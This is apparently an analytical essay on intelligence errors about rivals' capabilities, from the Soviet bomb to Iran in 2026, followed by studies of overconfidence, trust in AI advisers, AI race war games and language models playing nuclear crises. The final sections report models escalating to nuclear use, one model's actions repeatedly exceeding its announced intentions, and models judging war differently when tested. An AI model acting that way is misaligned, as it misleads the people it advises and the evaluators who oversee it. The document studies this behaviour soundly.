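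The Soviet Union kept its bomb programme secret, so analysts reasoned from what it would need, above all uranium. The United States had almost all the known high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted equipment exports.

The analysts based their estimate of the pace of Soviet work on the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one Fermi's team first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb test in 31 months, so the analysts made January 1950 the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. Steury considers the American timetable a poor guide, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and German experts and knew for certain that a bomb would work. But the estimated pace was about right, since the Soviet test came 32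 months after the first Soviet reactor started in December 1946. The analysts had counted from a date six months too late, and their belief that uranium was scarce probably explains most of the remaining error.

The analysts had evidence against that belief. From December 1946, an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons could produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because known Soviet uranium reserves could not support them. They trusted pre-war geological surveys over current shipping records. Soviet miners were already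 working deposits in the Urals that Western agencies had no direct evidence of.

A system for detecting foreign nuclear tests showed that the estimate was wrong. The army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had told the air force to build it in 1947, although analysts did not expect a test soon. Burr (2009) describes how a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 collected radioactive debris on its filters. The system had given 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. This time laboratories confirmed that the debris came from a plutonium bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had issued another paper with the 1953 date. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months", counting from the earliest possible date rather than the most probable one.

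The test started a secret debate about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that scientists responded to the news in opposite ways. Conant and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, had supported work on the weapon but now opposed it, while the physicist Ernest Lawrence campaigned for it. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the project in a seven-minute meeting. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the decision, said that he and his three senior colleagues had seen no real choice, because the Soviet Union would certainly build the weapon if the United States did not.

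Truman also ordered a review of strategy, citing the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which called for a huge increase in military spending.

The wrong date probably affected when the United States made these decisions more than whether it made them. A correct forecast would not have prevented the Soviet bomb, and officials could have had the same debate in 1947. The shock made it harder to wait, but so did other events. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York recalls the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the founding of the People's Republic of China, both of which many in the West saw as the work of a single bloc.

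Misjudgement played a larger part in the next step. The day after announcing his decision, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, had been a Soviet spy. Several officials made the worst-case assumption that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer replied that there had been almost no useful information to give. Truman nevertheless approved preparations for production on 10 March, partly because of this fear, before anyone knew whether the weapon could be built.

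Some analysts also overcorrected. Within two weeks of Truman's announcement of the Soviet test, air force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States and return home. At the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons. But the expectation of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was sound. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came early enough to shock Washington again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

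### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 Soviet intelligence began watching for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme called RYAN. A CIA study (1997) traces the programme to a belief within the KGB, the Soviet security service, that the world balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union and making it more vulnerable.

Part of this belief came from a computer program. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, described the program in a top-secret 1990 report. KGB staff gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and calculated a Soviet score from a database of more than 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. They considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or, preferably, 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. Below 40, the country would be dangerously inferior,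 and its leaders might have to consider striking first.

Nobody could check the weights, because there had never been a nuclear war. At a score of 45, weights an eighth too generous to the Soviet Union would have hidden a fall to the danger line, and weights slightly too harsh could have caused a false alarm. The trend may well have been right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. The serious mistake was to infer from Soviet weakness that the United States would attack.

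Reports from abroad reinforced the mistake because Moscow read them as confirmation of the threat. KGB officers had orders to look for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the threat but reported the signs because Moscow wanted them.

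In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later reviewed the episode. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained the board's report, quotes its finding that the American officers in charge reduced the danger by doing nothing in response. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports the board's conclusion that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

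Accounts differ on how close the two sides came to war. Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, watched the exercise calmly. But the board thought Soviet leaders had depended heavily on the computer model during the scare. The board could draw on secret reporting, parts of which are still censored, while most of the Soviet leadership's files remain closed to historians.

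Miles's account fits Soviet actions better, since no known document shows Soviet leaders preparing to order a first strike. Even so, the CIA's study found genuine fear a more convincing explanation than pretence, and leaders can be afraid for years without coming close to deciding to attack. The established effects of RYAN are an expensive search for evidence and, more debatably, some military alerts.

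Western analysts misread the Soviet Union in the opposite way. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* recounts that Australia's main assessment agency believed the Soviet Union had strategic superiority and was confident it could win a nuclear war. Soviet leaders thought at the time that they were losing ground. In May 1984 a joint American estimate concluded that those leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and the board later criticised the estimate for being too sure. In the bargaining model, two sides that each overrate the other should find it easier to settle. This case shows why that offers little reassurance in a nuclear crisis, where a government that feels weak may fear that if it waits, it will lose the chance to strike at all.

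President Reagan seems to have drawn the right lesson quickly. A few days after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States should tell them nobody intended one.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon before 2010. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, whose experts knew most about uranium centrifuges, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enrichment.

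The tubes were nevertheless a main basis for the nuclear judgement. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had never interviewed. Analysts based the chemical weapons judgement on stocks that Iraq had not accounted for in the 1990s and on trucks in satellite photographs. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the CIA had believed, and analysts did not want Iraq to fool them again.

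Congress authorised force within two weeks of the estimate, and the invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive some programmes once sanctions ended. Like Khrushchev, he had a reason to seem stronger than he was, as the group found that he had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

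The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. In 2005, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything to do with Iraq's weapons. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. Jervis, who reviewed the case for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion, because Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to think that it still had some weapons.

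Better analysis might not have prevented the war either. President Bush had asked for an updated war plan in November 2001. According to the minutes of a British cabinet-level meeting on 23 July 2002, the head of MI6 reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Democratic senators, not the White House, had asked for the October estimate. Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East in the run-up to the war, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

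The dates alone do not settle the matter, because earlier assessments and governments that opposed the war had also credited Iraq with weapons. Bush and his advisers could have decided early because they sincerely believed those assessments. Two other facts count against this explanation. According to the October estimate, Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless he thought an American attack was about to destroy his regime, which should have made a threat seem less likely even if he had the weapons. UN inspectors then returned to Iraq and began to correct the estimate before the war. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion started, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

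The estimate probably did matter to people who were still undecided. It helped win votes in Congress and support from the public and from Britain. A government that has already decided on war may still need a frightening assessment to persuade others.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Russia planned to take control of Ukraine in about ten days, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and two colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre. Russia's security service, the FSB, had commissioned surveys that showed Ukrainians had little trust in their government. The surveys recorded opinion accurately enough, but it was wrong to conclude from them that people who disliked their president would not fight for their country.

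Many Western analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Analysts had counted Russian tanks, aircraft and missiles and studied the army reforms Russia announced after 2008. They knew less about how well Russian units were trained and supplied, and tended to judge the Ukrainian army by its collapse in 2014. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), also blame a small community of specialists who rarely challenged one another.

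This misjudgement shaped the Russian plan. Long columns advanced along a few roads, riot police travelled with them to control the cities, and many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war. Airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport near Kyiv so that more troops could follow. A commander who expected months of heavy resistance would not have sent so few troops in so many directions. By early April Russia had withdrawn from all of northern Ukraine.

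It is less certain that the error caused the invasion itself. Vladimir Putin had political aims in Ukraine that did not depend on the quality of either army, and nobody outside his circle knows what odds he would have accepted. After the failure at Kyiv exposed the mistake, he narrowed the campaign to the east and south and kept fighting. An accurate assessment would probably have led him to change the plan, and perhaps to delay it, but it might not have prevented the war.

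The battle for Kyiv was also closer than it looks in hindsight. Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that Russian forces north of the city at first outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. If the landing at Hostomel had succeeded, people might now cite the 72-hour forecast as a good one.

American and British intelligence judged Russia's intentions correctly and warned of the invasion for months while the French and German governments doubted it. But they underestimated Ukraine's strength, and this affected aid. Before the war, allies sent mainly portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, which a guerrilla resistance could also use after a defeat, and the United States moved its embassy out of Kyiv ten days before the attack. American howitzers came only in April and longer-range rockets in June, after Ukraine had shown that it could use them.

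Pessimism about the Ukrainian army explains only part of the delay in aid, because fear of escalation also slowed it. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

A year later, many Western politicians and commentators expected too much of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. In a leaked assessment from that February, American analysts forecast only modest gains. The offensive went ahead despite this forecast, which proved roughly correct.

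### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Nobody disputed that Iran was getting closer to being able to build one. IAEA inspectors were measuring a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. haqqin.az's *Новые данные разведки* cites Reuters sources as saying that American analysts thought Iran could produce a weapon in three to six months if it decided to.

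Israel attacked on 13 June, claiming that Iran had begun to turn its uranium into a weapon, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. President Trump, asked that week about his own agencies' judgement, replied that he did not care what Gabbard had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. So the published American estimate did not drive the decision to bomb. Israel's assessment may have driven its attack, but outsiders have not seen enough of the evidence to judge that assessment. Israel also had a military window of opportunity, because it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah.

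Officials then disagreed about what the bombing had achieved. Trump claimed at once that it had "obliterated" the sites.

| Date | Who made the assessment | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DIA, preliminary and leaked | Programme set back by a few months |
| June 2025 | Director of the CIA | Key facilities destroyed and would take years to rebuild |
| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | Programme set back by one to two years |
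| Later in 2025 | US intelligence, according to Reuters' sources | Nine to twelve months needed for a weapon, up from three to six |
| May 2026 | US intelligence, according to Reuters' sources | Still nine to twelve months |

These assessments conflict less than the public argument suggested. Rebuilding the enrichment plants could take years, but a country that already has uranium enriched to 60% could enrich enough for a first bomb in a small hidden plant. On the later figures, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need, which is nearer to the DIA's early view than to the Pentagon's. The DIA had low confidence in that view, and in August 2025 the defence secretary dismissed the agency's director. Officials did not publicly give the leaked assessment as the reason, but other analysts could easily have concluded that it was.

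The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. The strikes that spring mostly hit conventional military targets, which helps to explain why the estimate did not change in May. White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales told Reuters that the 2025 operation had destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities and that the new one had devastated the defence industry that shielded Iran's pursuit of a weapon. If the 2025 strikes had ended the danger, preventing an Iranian bomb was a weak reason for a second war unless Iran was rebuilding.

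The uranium is now the main uncertainty. In June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg enriched to 60%. In August 2026 Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs, if it processed the uranium further. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Iran has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

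The strikes damaged the programme, but they also led Iran to shut out inspectors, who had been the best means of measuring it. The figure of 441 kg is 17 months old. A government inclined to worst-case assumptions will treat an underground site that nobody can inspect as a bomb factory, even though it may be empty. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another such site, Pickaxe Mountain. An agreement could restore inspections, but International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that Trump sees no need for one and that Iranian officials refuse to send the uranium abroad. There is little public evidence on whether the attacks have made Iran's leaders more determined to build a weapon.

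### Choosing cases by their failure

Historians and official inquiries study these episodes because somebody made a serious mistake or because a war followed. Correct estimates rarely get the same scrutiny. An accurate warning may also prevent the event it predicted, and then look like a false alarm.

Errors can look much more common than they are if they are more likely than successes to become famous. Suppose governments make 1,000 important capability assessments and get 100 of them wrong. If one in five of the wrong assessments becomes famous but only one in a hundred of the right ones does, there will be 20 famous errors and 9 famous successes. Errors would then make up 69% of the cases historians know well, but only 10% of all the assessments.

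The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that researchers who pick only cases with a certain outcome cannot tell what causes it, because the supposed cause may be just as common where the outcome did not occur. To learn whether overestimates lead to war, they would also need to study overestimates that did not lead to war and wars between governments that had judged each other correctly. The United States has also declassified far more of its old estimates than Russia, China or Iran have, which biases the choice of cases further by making American mistakes, and the dissenters who turned out to be right, easier to find.

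The five cases can still show how an error arises and reaches a decision, as when analysts in 1947 trusted a geological survey over shipping records, or when Russian planners sent riot police towards Kyiv. But we can't tell from them whether errors like those over the missile gap and Iraq occur in one assessment in ten or one in a thousand. Estimating the rate requires a complete set of judgements recorded before anyone knew the outcome, including those nobody had reason to remember.

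## Experiments and simulations: how people and language models judge strength and act on it

Complete sets of intelligence judgements recorded before the outcomes were known are rare. The psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence manager Alan Barnes came close to a complete set in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). They scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East. The analysts had given these forecasts numerical probabilities in their ordinary work, so the sample was not limited to famous failures.

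The analysts usually gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they rated as likely happened more often than they had predicted and events they rated as unlikely less often. They were most underconfident about hard questions and those that mattered most to policy.

### Overconfidence among officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found the opposite fault in a much larger sample. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials who were attending four advanced military colleges and came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each participant was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each one was true. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others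 were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

| Officials' judgement of a statement | How often such statements were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 90% | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements about present facts, though the forecasts may have been harder to get right.

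Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives 90% to statements that are true 57% of the time scores about 0.35, while answering 57% would score 0.245. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68% of them did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

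The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that they lost the benefit of what they knew, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Reading for two minutes about earlier groups' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than the score for answering 50% to everything.

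Overconfidence can lead a government to neglect a real danger as well as to respond to an imaginary one. Suppose a government responds to any threat that is at least 20% likely. An official who thinks a threat is 10% likely will advise against responding, but in Friedman's survey, the statements that officials rated 10% likely to be true were true about a third of the time. The survey's figures would not apply exactly to real threats, because they depend on which statements Friedman chose.

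Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance that a statement he gave them was true. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An agency that asks only whether a rival is building a weapon may therefore get a higher estimate than one that also asks what else could explain the evidence. Friedman's example is Iraq's aluminium tubes, which turned out to be for conventional rockets, not for enriching uranium.

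### Why the Canadian analysts did better

The Canadian analysts were writing about a region they followed professionally, in reports that others would read and use, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects with little at stake. Friedman therefore presents his results as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis. He argues that intuition still matters because leaders often act on it. For example, senior officials in the Bush administration simply assumed that American forces could stabilise Iraq after the invasion.

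Accountability may also have helped the analysts. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* points to it as the key to accurate intelligence forecasts, and suggests that a lack of it may explain why only four of the 40 breakthroughs that the magazine *Technology Review* predicted had passed $10 billion in sales. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with these records, because the accountable forecasters were also specialists with more time.

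Analysts also have some choice about what to forecast. A specialist can write that a government will probably survive the year, which is usually safe, while Friedman's officials had to answer the questions he set. Harder questions are a less likely explanation, because Mandel and Barnes's analysts became more underconfident on hard questions.

Neither study separately tests assessments of a rival's hidden weapons. The closest evidence is Nicholas Miller's study, cited by Friedman, of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but the later ones were better. Friedman also cites a study of 99 forecasts by American analysts, which found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. A finished intelligence estimate may therefore be less overconfident than the officials who read it.

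### Confidence and the decision to attack

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues examined whether overconfident people are more likely to start a war. About 200 volunteers played in pairs as the leaders of two countries that both claimed a newly discovered diamond deposit. Before the game, each volunteer predicted how they would rank among all the players. During the game, they could negotiate, build up their armed forces or attack.

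On average, the players expected to do better than most of the others, which cannot be true of a whole group. Those who ranked themselves higher were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. The researchers also measured testosterone, but could not separate its effect from other differences between men and women.

This is some of the most direct experimental evidence for the link between optimism and war in the bargaining model. But Johnson and colleagues measured the players' confidence without manipulating it, so a competitive temperament might have caused both the high self-ranking and the attack. The players also rated their own skill at a game, while a government has to estimate a particular enemy's strength. And a volunteer suffers very little from losing an imaginary war, whereas a real leader must worry about advisers, a public and an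 army.

### Trusting an AI adviser too much or too little

An official who takes advice from an AI system also has to assess the system's own capability. Overestimating it leads to automation bias, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Underestimating it leads to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a military scenario, and could change their first answer after seeing a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst.

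People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A little training could therefore do harm if it taught people what AI can do but not where it fails. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people were in their own judgement, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. The last result suggests that a supplier's claims can affect decisions before a user has seen the system make a mistake.

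Such a claim could make an operator less accurate. Suppose an operator identifies 70% of aircraft correctly without help, and a system identifies 80% in tests. Always following the system would raise the operator's accuracy by ten percentage points at the tested rate, but lower it by ten if the system identifies only 60% in bad weather. The operator needs to know how accurate the system is in current conditions, which a test average does not show.

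The participants were members of the public making a simple choice, with no commander, no crew and no enemy trying to deceive them. The experiment shows that knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it, but we cannot use the results to estimate how often a trained air-defence crew would make either mistake.

### People playing a race for advanced AI

War games can combine secrecy, rivalry and AI, but they give researchers somewhat less control over what is being tested. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams represented governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represented technology companies.

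Each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and they may keep their policies or research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The goal is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Players behaved as if they could not trust what their rivals told them. They used cyber-espionage widely, and in games with secret research, success often depended on breaking into a rival's systems or keeping the rival out. Many teams publicly accused others of what they were privately doing themselves. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until certain safety research is done, then continues in secret. This resembles the bargaining model, in which neither side can take the other's word about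 its strength.

Late agreements rarely worked. Teams often began to negotiate only when the decisive technology was close, and some that reached a deal broke it in the closing minutes. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and agreed on ways to verify each other's actions.

Several teams often reached the decisive technology on the last turn. The facilitator then rolled dice to decide whether each team's system was safe, and a single unsafe system would spoil the outcome for everyone. If two systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be 64%.

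Races often divided the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, conclude that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The game's ending may explain some of the difference because, unlike a government, a team about to lose on the last turn does not have to live with the consequences of a war. Players also sometimes attacked because companies on the other side were neglecting safety.

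Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not record what each team believed about its rivals, so we can't tell whether the attackers had overestimated their rivals. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they regularly exchanged impressions, so their accounts are not independent.

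The rules also produced some of the results. The designers arranged for companies to outpace governments unless the governments acted early, which helps explain why government policy was usually slow and reactive. Most players already worked on AI, were training to do so or had an interest in its risks, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about these risks is common. The game is useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but not for estimating how likely a real one is to fail.

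### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run a crisis game many more times with language models than with people. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models act for fictional countries and found that all five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They also devised a way to score escalation over time, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted to study legal and moral risks.

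Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. But describing the human players in the prompt as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

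*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives more recent and much more detailed evidence. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state has more nuclear weapons and the other has a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

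In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from that intention. Both sides choose at the same time.

The models choose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's ladder. They see a description of each action but not the value Payne uses to score it. Complete surrender is −95, a full-scale conventional assault is 80, a tactical nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

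The game gives each side its share of total conventional and nuclear power. Unlike the analysts of 1960, the models therefore had little need to estimate the rival's capabilities, but they had to judge how the rival would use them.

### How well the models judged their opponents

The table gives the accuracy of the models' forecasts in points on the hidden scale, along with their results against the other models.

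| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias | 6 too high | 43 too low | 55 too high |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents, and Gemini too little. The accuracy of all these forecasts is hard to judge because the scale puts conventional steps close together and nuclear steps far apart. A forecast of limited border probing (50) is only 50 points off if the opponent launches an all-out conventional war (100), but after the first nuclear strike, a forecast that is wrong by one step can be 150 points off.

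An average also hides the errors that decide games. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won. Averaged over Claude's roughly 190 forecasts, that 600-point error adds only about 3 points.

Gemini made a similar mistake near the end of another game. It predicted that its superior arsenal would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. In both games, the opponent's earlier restraint had made the forecast look sound, but the approaching deadline changed the opponent's behavior.

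Models also misread each other's reasons. When Claude's actions went beyond what it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor control in its written assessment. But the mismatches seem to have followed a pattern that worked in Claude's favour. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, which include the first tactical nuclear strike, its actions went further than announced 70% of the time. Opponents could see the recent mismatches in the game's record but did not adjust to them.

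### How often the models escalated

According to Payne, 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every action valued at 450 or more. Two of those actions are threats to attack cities, and in one game Claude described the first of them in its reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use". The 95% could therefore include games without a nuclear strike.

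All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions and the game's accident rule raised them to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. Under this rule, any action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent does not learn that it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

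No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

### How the rules and prompts encouraged escalation

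The rules rewarded this behavior. Each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory, and the gain depends on the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead in territory wins the game outright. Severe fighting also wears down both armies, but the number of people killed does not affect the result. A player who makes a concession while the other side attacks falls further behind.

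Another rule rewards the first use of nuclear weapons, though Payne included it to preserve the distinction between threatening to use them and using them. A threat against cities has its full effect on territory only if somebody has already used a tactical nuclear weapon. Before that, it counts as a much weaker threat.

The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that backing down would cause their allies to defect. In another, about a feared first strike, they read that failing to act first meant certain destruction and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that escalates after reading this may be following the scenario closely. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that the models would refuse to compromise in a crisis where compromise could bring peace.

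Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear use. An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, based on almost 32,000 decisions in a simpler game, had also found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. The scenario clearly did not determine everything, but we cannot infer from differences under one set of rules how aggressive any of the models would be under another.

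The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. But the two groups used different scenarios, and some of the deadline scenarios put the country's survival at stake. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He has some evidence that the deadline itself mattered. GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when the deadline was not enforced, and it used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral rights, where the prompt described a risk of economic decline but not destruction.

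The study included only 21 games, so many of these comparisons rest on a few results. Payne had no human players in the same scenarios, so the study cannot show whether people would have escalated less under these rules. It also does not show what happens when a model advises a leader who can question or ignore it. Still, the findings are a practical reason to test such a system under time pressure, because a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another.

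### Acting on a doubtful warning

The first-strike scenario comes closest to testing how a model acts on a wrong assessment. It includes a warning that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. Both sides appear to receive the same warning before either has acted, so at the start of the game nothing the opponent has done supports it.

Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. By then it had evidence besides the warning, because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced a final nuclear warning while gradually stepping up its nuclear actions. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted on the first turn that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions and later won.

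These two games had different opponents and cannot establish which response is typical of either model. They do show that a false warning need not lead to an attack if the player considers how reliable the warning is. It is harder to know whether a model would be as cautious outside a game. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates that models' judgements about war can change when they are being tested, and a model may easily recognise a scenario this alarming as a test.

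## How AI capability evaluations go wrong, and by how much

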